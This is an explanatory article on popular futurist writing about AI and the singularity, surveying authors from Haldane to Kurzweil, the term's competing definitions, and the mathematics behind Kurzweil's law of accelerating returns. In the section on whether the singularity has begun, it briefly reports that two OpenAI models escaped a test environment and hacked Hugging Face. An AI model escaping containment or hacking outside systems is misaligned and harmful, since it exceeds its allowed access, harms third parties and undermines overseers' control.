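# Popular futurist writing on AI, biotechnology and human enhancement, and public expectations of the singularity

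## The authors, the books and the talks

Popular futurist writers use books, articles and talks to tell a general audience how technology will change human life over the coming decades. The genre has older roots, but it took its present form in the 1980s. Its best-known author is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil and similar writers say that several technologies are improving together, fast enough to change what it means to be human within many of their readers' lifetimes. They often call that change the singularity, though authors use the word in several senses, and a few of them predict the year it will happen.

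Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that requires thought when people do it, such as translating a letter or finding a proof. Futurist authors who write about its consequences usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. Biotechnology is engineering with living material, such as reading and editing genes or growing tissue. Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules, a few billionths of a metre. Chip makers and chemists already do a modest form of this when they make very fine components and particles, but futurist authors tend to mean tiny machines that would assemble objects molecule by molecule or repair cells from inside the body.

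Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise healthy people's abilities or lifespan above the normal range, as opposed to treating illness. Sometimes one device could do both. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, pointed to retinal implants under development at Stanford University that let blind people see, which is treatment, and that might also improve normal vision, which would be enhancement. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use enhancement to overcome biological limits such as ageing. Many of the authors hold this view, though by no means all.

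### Between fiction and forecasting

Futurist writing has always overlapped with science fiction. In February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper on the future of science to a Cambridge society called the Heretics, and he published it as a short book, *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* (Haldane, 1924). He presented part of his forecast as a history essay written by "a rather stupid undergraduate" 150 years later. In the essay an artificial alga feeds the world and turns the sea purple, and scientists produce the first baby grown outside the womb in 1951. Haldane then said in his own voice that such births were neither impossible nor improbable, so readers could judge this as a prediction. He also distinguished H. G. Wells's fantastic romances from his predictions, and found Wells "singularly modest" as a prophet. In 1902 Wells had ventured only that aircraft would be of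 practical use in war by 1950.

Academic forecasters such as the psychologist Philip Tetlock ask many people precisely worded questions, collect their probabilities, and score them once the outcomes are known. A futurist book, by contrast, is usually one person's argument and seldom gives a probability. An early exception is *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, in which the crystallographer J. D. Bernal gave his scheme for remaking humanity "about an even chance of occurring". The physicist Michio Kaku saw the weakness of relying on one person's view, and wrote in *Visions* that his forecasts were different because he had interviewed more than 150 scientists over the years. The interviews gave him more views to draw on, but he still decided what to make of them.

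Company and industry roadmaps are narrower than popular futurist writing. For years the chip industry kept a shared roadmap of how fast transistors should shrink, and manufacturers raced to beat it. The programmer Dan Luu, who has graded the predictions of many well-known futurists, followed those roadmaps at the time. He recalls that semiconductor engineers knew which physical effects were about to slow the shrinking, while Kurzweil looked at the general shape of the curve and expected it to steepen. Engineers need to know about the next few years of one technology, but general readers want to know what life will be like, so futurists must also forecast medicine, work and family life, and nobody is an expert in all of those.

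### The main works

The list below gives the works that other authors in the genre cite, answer or resemble most, each with its central claim.

- Haldane, in *Daedalus* (1924), argues that biology has replaced physics and chemistry as the centre of scientific interest and that its inventions will shock people first and seem natural later.
- Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), pictures people who swap most of the body for machinery, join their minds together and live in space.
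- Alvin Toffler, in *Future Shock* (1970), holds that change is arriving faster than people and institutions can absorb it.
- K. Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), describes molecular machines that could build almost anything cheaply, cure disease, and do terrible damage if they copied themselves out of control.
- Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicts in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years, and that people may transfer their own minds into machines.
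- Kurzweil, in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), expects computing to keep accelerating, with a worldwide information network in the 1990s and a computer victory over the world chess champion by 1998.
- Kaku, in *Visions* (1997), claims that science has largely uncovered the basic rules of matter, life and computation and will spend the next century putting them to use.
- Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), forecasts machines more intelligent than people and sets out what he expects for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.
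- Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warns in the magazine essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000) that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could reproduce beyond anyone's control, and urges researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.
- Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), predicts human-level AI by 2029 and a merger of people with machines by 2045.
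- Aubrey de Grey, writing with Michael Rae in *Ending Aging* (2007), treats ageing as a handful of kinds of damage that medicine could learn to repair.
- The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *Homo Deus* (in English in 2016), suggests that people who have tamed famine, plague and war will next seek immortality and godlike powers, and may lose their authority to algorithms on the way.
- Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues with Michael Bhaskar in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that AI and synthetic biology will spread cheaply to almost everyone and that states have to find some way of containing them.
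- Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both of his 2005 dates.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), contend that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everybody.
- Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay by the head of the AI company Anthropic, warns that AI is about to give humanity almost unimaginable power and that its institutions may not be mature enough to handle it.

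### Hope and fear

These authors mostly agree about what the technology will be able to do, though some are delighted by it and others are frightened. The clearest example is Joy, who began to worry in 1998, when he met Kurzweil at a conference and Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy found the forecast roughly plausible and asked what would happen if one malicious or careless person had a technology that can copy itself.

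This mixture of hope and fear goes back to the earliest books. Haldane opened *Daedalus* by recalling a 1915 battle in which the men looked like servants of the smoke and shells, and he wondered whether humanity was becoming a parasite on its own machinery. Bertrand Russell replied in the same series with *Icarus*, fearing that powerful groups would use science to increase their power. Bernal strongly favoured the transformation but thought the danger would never shrink, because people take greater risks as they learn more.

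Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* sets out what AI might do for biology, neuroscience, economic development and peace, while his *The Adolescence of Technology* covers the risks. Both rest on a trend in AI capability. According to Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, if the relation between computing power and ability that has held for over a decade holds for only another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even Yudkowsky, now among the most alarmed of these writers, still has ambitions for humanity that include perfect health and immortality, as Farrell (2026) notes in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*.

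Joy is alarmed by the superhuman machines that the enthusiasts welcome, but he took much of his picture from Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler, so his agreement that such machines are coming adds little independent evidence. Critics who reject the picture are more useful on this point. One is Adam Becker, a theoretical physicist turned science writer who wrote *More Everything Forever* (2025). Advisor Perspectives' *Future Schlock* (2026) describes his book as a jaundiced survey of the end-times stories that rich technologists tell themselves.

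### How the ideas travel

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) writes that the idea of a singularity spread over several decades from science fiction to popular science magazines and only then to professional philosophers. He dates its wide popularity to the 2000s and credits this mainly to two of Kurzweil's books and partly to the internet.

Futurist writers have always reached the public mainly through books, but reliable circulation figures are scarce. The American edition of *Daedalus* went through nine printings between April 1924 and June 1925, though the publisher's list doesn't give the size of any of them. *Future Shock* sold millions of copies and came out in dozens of languages, according to TheWrap's *Alvin Toffler, ‘Future Shock’ Author, Dies at 87*, but that sales figure is an obituary writer's round number and only indicates the order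 of magnitude. Toffler was good at coining phrases and reassuring readers. He adapted "future shock" from "culture shock", as the Los Angeles Times' *Alvin Toffler, author of 1970 bestseller ‘Future Shock,’ dies at 87* (2016) noted. According to an Associated Press obituary in the South China Morning Post, few people did more to persuade the public that the upheavals were part of a larger and more hopeful story.

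The evidence for Kurzweil's latest book comes mostly from people with a commercial interest. On its page for *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Penguin Random House calls the book an instant New York Times bestseller, which anyone can check against the newspaper's lists. The publisher also makes the advertising claims that the book's 2005 predecessor started a worldwide movement and that Kurzweil's predictions have largely come true.

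Talks and films bring the arguments to people who would not read a long book. Kurzweil and de Grey both spoke in 2005 at events run by TED, a conference organisation that puts short lectures online for free, and Joy followed in 2006. Kaku has had a syndicated American radio show since 2006 and often appears on television. The documentary *Transcendent Man* follows Kurzweil's life, and *Plug & Pray* (2010) sets him against Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and one of his major critics. In February 2011 *Time* magazine put the subject on its cover with the words "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The Canadian band Our Lady Peace also made a rock album on the same theme, *Spiritual Machines* (2000).

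Live events reach far fewer people, who are presumably much more interested. The annual Singularity Summits were drawing nearly a thousand participants when Hutter wrote. Singularity University, which Kurzweil founded in 2008 with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, sells executives courses on fast-moving technologies.

In 2026 the ideas spread mostly through shorter pieces. In *What Happens With Stone Age Brains + Godlike Tools?*, a podcast episode with the author Steven Kotler, the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2026) asked whether an "age of abundance" is coming and whether it would be good for people. In October the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman declared humans "godlike as a species". Shah (2026) replied to him point by point in *The Divine Human*, objecting among other things that a brain gets much of its intelligence from its body. News outlets also repeat individual predicted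 dates, and a reader who sees only the headline gets the date without the argument for it. In *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, an article on an Israeli news site, Gefen (2026) reported Kurzweil's newest forecast but noted that scientists were far from convinced. In November a Croatian newspaper reprinted a Popular Mechanics article, Orf's *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (2026), whose title translates as "Humans will reach the singularity within 19 years".

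### Why Kurzweil

Kurzweil was an inventor for decades before he became famous for his predictions. In 1965, as a teenager, he played a piano piece on American television that had been composed by a computer he had built. He studied under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in 1976 he presented a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people. The musician Stevie Wonder got the first production model, and their later conversation led to the Kurzweil K250, a synthesizer that imitated a grand piano. A speech recognition program followed in 1987. President Clinton gave him the National Medal of Technology in 1999, and in 2012 Google hired him to work on machine learning and language. He has also written health books with the physician Terry Grossman, and has arranged for a cryonics company to preserve his body if he dies before medicine can save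 him.

By his own account, Kurzweil took up forecasting for business reasons. He writes that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so around 1980 he began collecting data on how fast various technologies were improving, to design products for the world that would exist when he finished them. From this data he developed the law of accelerating returns, his claim that the price-performance and capacity of information technologies grow exponentially and that the rate of growth itself rises. He extends the law to medicine because, he argues, the sequencing of the genome has made biology an information technology too. His inventions show that he could judge the near future of reading machines and synthesizers, but they are much weaker evidence that the same method works for ageing or the human mind.

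Later authors keep returning to Kurzweil. Suleyman, by then the head of Microsoft's AI division, strongly endorsed *The Singularity Is Nearer* (his endorsement is reproduced on The National CIO Review's page of the same name). In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026), who is no admirer of Kurzweil, went back to his own 2005 review of Kurzweil's book and found that the book had anticipated nearly all the claims he had been reading lately.

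The other reason is that Kurzweil made enough dated predictions for people to check. Luu found most of Toffler's predictions too vague to score, and most of the designer Jacque Fresco's too far in the future. Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct. But Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7 percent correct.

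## What "the singularity" means

Futurist authors took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or a theory stops giving usable answers. They have applied it to several claims about the future, and an event that fits one claim may not fit another. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites a count of nine overlapping versions. Four matter most here, and each goes back to a particular text.

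The idea of the singularity is older than the term. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration". According to Fisher and Severini, he used the rate at which coal extraction was doubling as a guide to technological progress in general, and later extended the law to thought. By 1909 he had predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Taken literally, the forecast failed, since 2025 has passed and technology still advances at a finite rate.

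### Four texts

The mathematician John von Neumann may have been the first to use the word about human history, but the evidence is a friend's one-sentence paraphrase in an obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living as they had. The paraphrase contains no date and no mention of intelligent machines. In von Neumann's sense, the singularity is the end of human life in its familiar form, whatever technology causes it. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann's forecasts about the Second World War were amazingly accurate, but that he expected another calamity almost immediately after it.

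The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

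Good's argument doesn't show that continual improvement would lead to an explosion in intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) supposes that each generation of machines gains only half as much intelligence as the generation before. If the first machine has intelligence 1 and the first gain is ½, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, so the machines improve forever but never pass 2. Good's argument therefore also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly, which his definition of the machine doesn't guarantee.

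Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and wrote about it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In an extract in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicts that people will "soon" create intelligences greater than their own, and that they will be no more able to see past that point in history than into the "knotted space-time" of a black hole. He was thinking partly of fiction. A novelist who believed this could no longer write a realistic story set more than a century ahead, unless a nuclear war in between kept the world intelligible.

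Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) expected the technology for superhuman intelligence within thirty years. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Superhuman intelligence might come from computers, from a network that "wakes up", from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. Beyond that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought von Neumann had used the term for ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb.

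In Vinge's sense, the singularity is therefore a limit on prediction caused by minds greater than ours. The limit is probably not total. One contributor to an online debate about the idea, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, argued that people might be like ants beside such minds and still predict some of their behaviour, as ants can predict some of ours. Vinge himself named human extinction as one possible outcome. A more defensible claim is that people could no longer forecast much of what they most care about.

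In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil uses "the singularity" to mean the merger of people with machines, which he dates to about 2045, some sixteen years after machines match people. Vinge had listed close links between people and computers as only one route to superhuman intelligence. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil expects intelligence to then spread out from Earth and reorganise matter across the universe to compute as well as possible.

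Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century combine acceleration, a sharp break in history and superhuman intelligence. Yet Ulam's sentence, which Eden treats as the canonical definition of the break, does not mention superhuman intelligence. Eden's distinction between a singularity of machines and one of enhanced people is more useful, because readers who confuse the two can easily mistake a warning for a promise. Authors often present the first as a threat to human existence and usually present the second as a triumph.

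### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

All four versions involve acceleration, and the word itself suggests something running off to infinity. Whether it does depends on the kind of growth. Let x be some measure of technology, such as calculations per second per dollar, with x₀ its value at the start and k a positive constant. If technology improves in proportion to its present level, then

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x₀·e^(kt).

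This is exponential growth, in which the quantity doubles at regular intervals. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is still finite on any date.

Now suppose that better technology also raises the percentage rate at which technology improves. In the simplest case that rate is itself proportional to x, so

dx/dt = kx².

Dividing by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, which rearranges to

x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t).

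The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x₀), and x grows without limit as t approaches that date. This is hyperbolic growth, which does have a singularity in the mathematician's sense. The table compares the two for x₀ = 1 and k = 0.05, so both start out growing at 5 percent a year.

| Years from start | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4 |
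| 17.5 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.72 | infinite |

The hyperbolic quantity takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Hutter quotes an argument by Yudkowsky with the same structure. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems take over the research. Two years after they match people, their speed doubles. They then do two years' work in one, so the next doubling takes a year and the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

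Hutter finds this the most compelling argument for a singularity, but he expects the laws of physics to prevent a strict one, because they limit how much computing matter can do. The equation would stop being a good description at some point before the date when it reaches infinity. He also distinguishes speed from intelligence. If everyone in a simulated society speeds up equally, it isn't clear that anyone inside would experience an explosion. Vinge had made a similar point, doubting that a dog's mind running very fast would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life.

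Kurzweil's growth curves stay finite on every date. His law of accelerating returns says that the rate of growth itself rises, but a rising rate isn't enough to make growth hyperbolic, which would mean reaching infinity on a finite date. A double exponential such as x = e^(e^(ct)), with c a positive constant, eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential and is still finite on every date. (Hutter notes that Kurzweil has also drawn singular plots, and warns readers to be wary of how people select the data for such plots.) An ordinary exponential curve also has no special point on it. Any stretch looks like any other once the vertical axis is rescaled, so 2045 stands out only if someone first chooses a level that matters.

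Walsh makes the same distinction with the functions 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, and 2^t, which is finite for every t. He observes that many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, the second kind. He adds that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on how it is measured, since exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This doesn't refute Kurzweil, because finite change could still transform human life, but it means that he has to defend his date with arguments about brains and machines. Adams had the same problem, because coal output that doubles steadily never becomes infinite.

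### Three test cases

Three imagined futures make the differences easier to see. In one, AI surpasses human experts but daily life stays ordinary. In another, superhuman AI arrives and nobody merges with it. In a third, technology keeps growing exponentially at a steady rate.

| Case | Von Neumann: familiar human life ends | Good: machines design ever better machines | Vinge: superhuman minds defeat prediction | Kurzweil: people merge with AI |
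|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses experts, daily life ordinary | No | Only if a runaway follows | Not while people can still foresee what comes next | No |
| Superhuman AI, no merger | Only if life changes beyond recognition | Yes, if a runaway follows | Yes | No |
| Steady exponential growth | Only if people can't carry on as before | Not by itself | Not by itself | Only once it produces a merger |

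It is hardest to tell whether a singularity has begun when daily life continues as normal. Good's definition requires a machine to surpass humans at every intellectual activity, so a system that beats doctors and mathematicians but can't run a research programme doesn't qualify. If a system can do everything, an intelligence explosion could be under way in a few laboratories before anyone else's life changes. Vinge expected the triggering event to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved, so normal daily life doesn't rule it out. But if people can still make sensible plans years later, they haven't reached the point where Vinge thought prediction would fail.

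A future with superhuman AI but no merger between humans and machines is plausible, and it would count as a singularity under Vinge's definition but not Kurzweil's. Steady exponential growth fits Kurzweil's account best, since he needs the trend to continue until the merger becomes possible. It fits Vinge's account poorly, because his singularity is a point beyond which the future can't be predicted, and a quantity that doubles on schedule is easy to extrapolate.

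### Has it begun?

Since 2025, several heads of AI companies have said that the singularity is close or already here. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known statement in his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary beyond which nothing can return, and the singularity lies further in, at the centre. Taken literally, the metaphor means that the singularity has become unavoidable, but not that it has already happened.

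The rest of the essay describes a milder singularity than any of the four texts does. Altman calls AI's help with AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning an early form of Good's loop. He expects the 2030s to be wildly different in some ways, but thinks people will still love their families and swim in lakes. "The singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly," he writes, and progress is "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is a fair description of exponential growth, which accelerates but lacks the sharp break that was the reason for borrowing the word "singularity".

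Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, went further in January 2026. He said on a podcast that humanity had entered the singularity, which he also compared to an event horizon (LaPresse, 2026). He also called 2026 "the year of the Singularity" (Electrek, 2026). Later that month he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be by 2027 at the latest (*Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here*, The Star, 2026). In Good's or Vinge's sense, a smarter-than-human machine would cause the singularity, so Musk had announced it before he expected its cause to exist. In February he called a social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity (Ma, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, 2026).

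Altman's wording changed in July. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast *Relentless*. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interpreted this to mean that AI can now improve itself. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Musk was soon repeating that "we are in the Singularity". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, instead placed humanity in its "foothills", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Amodei prefers "the AI exponential", a term that, unlike "singularity", doesn't imply reaching infinity.

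These claims are most plausible if "singularity" is used in Good's sense. Axios reported that AI systems were producing original discoveries and automating parts of AI research, and that OpenAI credited a new model with solving or substantially advancing ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. But people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, so the systems weren't improving AI on their own. The hack of Hugging Face is weaker evidence. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an analyst said that the models had been pursuing a task people gave them and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

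In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered several definitions and rejected the claim that the singularity has arrived under each. He argued that people haven't merged with AI and can still switch it off. To test Good's definition, he used ten tasks from an earlier bet about what AI could do, and counted at most two that current systems could manage. This is a rough test, since a machine could fail some of the tasks while becoming very good at AI research. His complaint that the executives never define the word is harder to answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez similarly argues that if the singularity can begin while daily life seems normal, as in Altman's gradual version, every new capability can be taken as a sign that it has arrived.

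By December Altman was again placing the singularity in the future. In a podcast episode released on December 6, he agreed with the San Francisco crowd that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). In the same conversation he called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). That is very close to Vinge's sense of the singularity. "On the eve" is the more consistent wording under that sense, because Altman wanted to preserve an ability that people would already have lost if they were in the singularity.

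## The law of accelerating returns

Because Kurzweil's growth curves never reach infinity, he needs some other way to get from the history of computers to a date. He worked out the reasoning in an essay, *the Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), which starts with a complaint about other forecasters. A short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so people tend to assume that change will continue at today's pace. Kurzweil recalls a panel on which a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. He agreed that they were a hundred years away at the current rate of progress. But the rate doubles every decade, he said, so the work would take only 25 calendar years. (A steady doubling gives about thirty, but Kurzweil thinks the acceleration is itself speeding up.)

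*Reinventing humanity* uses similar arithmetic, with the rate of progress in 2000 as its baseline, to predict 20 years' worth of progress by 2014 and about 20,000 years' worth over the whole century. These figures are hard to check because there is no unit for a year of progress. Most of the argument relies on computing, where progress is easier to check.

### The argument in steps

1. Any one method of computing, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, improves along an S-curve: slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all.
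2. When a method levels off, engineers turn to a new one, which starts another S-curve.
3. Each generation of tools helps people design the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers.
4. Price-performance, meaning the calculations per second that a fixed sum buys, therefore grows exponentially across the whole series of methods.
5. As computing gets cheaper, people put more resources into developing it, so the growth rate itself rises.
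6. Forecasters can therefore extend the curve and read off the dates at which computing will reach a given power.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines use five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth technology. Randy Isaac, a research head at IBM, had suggested that Moore's law might be just a set of industry expectations and goals. Kurzweil replied that the growth began decades before the chip industry existed.

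In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to all technology and to biological evolution. By 2010 he was limiting it to information technologies. Some critics had pointed out that razors went from one blade to two to four, and asked where the eight-blade razors were. He answered that shavers are "not (yet) an information technology". He thinks medicine has already become one. But he needs a test for which fields count that doesn't depend on how fast they improve. Otherwise he could dismiss any field that fails to grow exponentially as not yet an information technology.

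### The model behind it

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the stock of knowledge about building computers, and a and b positive constants. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW.

This is ordinary exponential growth. He then supposes that spending on computing also grows exponentially, from N₀ at a rate r, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to spending times power:

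dW/dt = ab·N₀·e^(rt)·W, which gives W = W₀·exp[(ab·N₀/r)(e^(rt) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, as he wanted. (The solution printed in the essay simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly, but the equations themselves do give a double exponential.)

The result depends on the assumption that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. If ideas instead get harder to find, knowledge might accumulate only in proportion to the square root of W. With constant spending, W would then grow roughly like t², and each doubling would take longer than the last. With exponentially growing spending, W would eventually grow exponentially, but at a steady rate. The premise that better tools help build the next ones holds in both cases, so it isn't enough to establish the law.

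Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because independent improvements multiply each other's effects. But Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, research effort has to double in that time to keep progress steady. An industry can do that for a long time, and its price-performance chart will look the same as if each advance were speeding up the next.

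### How errors grow

Kurzweil gets his dates from a formula that he matched to the data for the twentieth century. If C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049.

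Small differences in the doubling time matter a great deal over such periods. The table assumes steady doubling.

| Doubling time | Growth over 20 years | Time to a million-fold gain | Delay if the target is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 1,050,000-fold | 20 years | 7 years |
| 18 months | about 10,300-fold | 30 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | about 1,000-fold | 40 years | 13 years |

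A forecaster who expects a quantity to double every year when it actually doubles every two years will overestimate it by a factor of about a thousand after twenty years and about a million after forty.

Kurzweil replies to people who doubt his figure for the brain that even errors of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years. The last column of the table broadly supports him, but a mistake about the doubling time is more serious. His curve assumes that the doubling time keeps shrinking. If it had stayed at its value for 2000, a little over 14 months, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of ten billion brains in about 2068 instead of 2049. With doubling every two years from 2000, this would take until about 2112.

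The 2045 date in *The Singularity Is Near* has a similar basis. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument with page references. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. He combined this with world spending on computing and a guess at how much machine computation would disrupt society. The 2001 formula reaches 10¹⁷ in about 2026, so he had become more cautious about the hardware by 2005.

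Chips have fallen behind the 2001 curve. *Chip performance per dollar*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, gives a high of 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, for Google's TPU v6e. An eight-bit calculation counts as eight bit-operations, so $1,000 buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ such calculations per second. That is roughly a fortieth of the brain estimate that the curve reaches around 2023, though inflation since 2001 explains nearly half of the shortfall. The average purchase buys less computing per dollar, because most of the money goes to Nvidia, which charges a relatively high margin. A fortyfold shortfall amounts to a delay of five years if performance per dollar doubles every year, or eleven if it doubles every two years.

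### Does another S-curve always follow?

The forecaster Theodore Modis has argued for years that anything that grows under competition eventually runs into limits. According to Fisher and Severini, he thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

Data from the early part of a curve can't easily settle this. The standard S-curve is the logistic,

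dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L),

where L is the ceiling. When x is 1 percent of the ceiling, it grows only 1 percent more slowly than an exponential would. At 10 percent of the ceiling it grows 10 percent more slowly, which is hard to see in noisy data, and by then there is room for only about three more doublings. Modis has had trouble with this too. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of people. In the United States the figure was around 92 percent when Fisher and Severini wrote, and still rising. (Modis had offered the number as a rough idea rather than a scientific forecast.)

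Kurzweil accepts that physics limits computing, but thinks the limit is very far away. Tyler Emerson defended him in the comments on *Singularity draft review* (Quiggin, 2005), citing an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer could perform about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. In 2001 Kurzweil expected computing to stay well short of the limits throughout this century, but by 2010 he expected it to reach them late in the century.

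A technology far from its physical limits has plenty of room to improve, but we can't infer from this how quickly engineers will improve it. People could travel far faster than they do without reaching any physical limit, yet Quiggin observed that the average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier, and often moved more slowly.

Kurzweil also has to show that a new method will arrive when the old one stops improving. He thinks that a stalled method creates pressure for research that produces the next one, but his chart contains four such changes, a small sample. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought it obvious that three-dimensional circuits would follow, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Chip makers now stack some components, but the AI chips that Google and Nvidia design are still silicon integrated circuits.

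Luu objects to the claim that the growth rate itself rises. For transistors, he writes, Kurzweil plotted several points from the silicon era and one much older point from before it, then fitted what looks like a cubic curve. The old point pulls the left end of the curve down, which makes the right end bend up, and Kurzweil read the bend as accelerating growth. The slowdowns that engineers saw coming included the end of Dennard scaling, which even undergraduate courses covered. Dennard scaling is the rule that smaller transistors use proportionately less power and can therefore run faster without overheating.

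Kurzweil can answer that he cares about calculations per dollar rather than transistor size. In 2010 he insisted that the double exponential in computing had held perfectly smoothly for 110 years, through two world wars and the Great Depression. That is some evidence that the trend is robust. But another of his examples, the capacity of a given amount of radio spectrum, has by his account doubled every thirty months since 1897. That is impressive exponential growth, but a constant doubling time means the growth rate has not increased.

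### Milestones and very long trends

Outside computing, Kurzweil relies partly on lists of milestones, such as the first cells, the Cambrian explosion, the wheel and the World Wide Web, which come at shorter and shorter intervals. Much of the data for these lists in the 2005 book came from Modis's research. The weakness is that someone has to choose the milestones. People know recent history in much more detail than ancient history, so a list that counts both the web and the Cambrian explosion as paradigm shifts will probably show them getting closer together.

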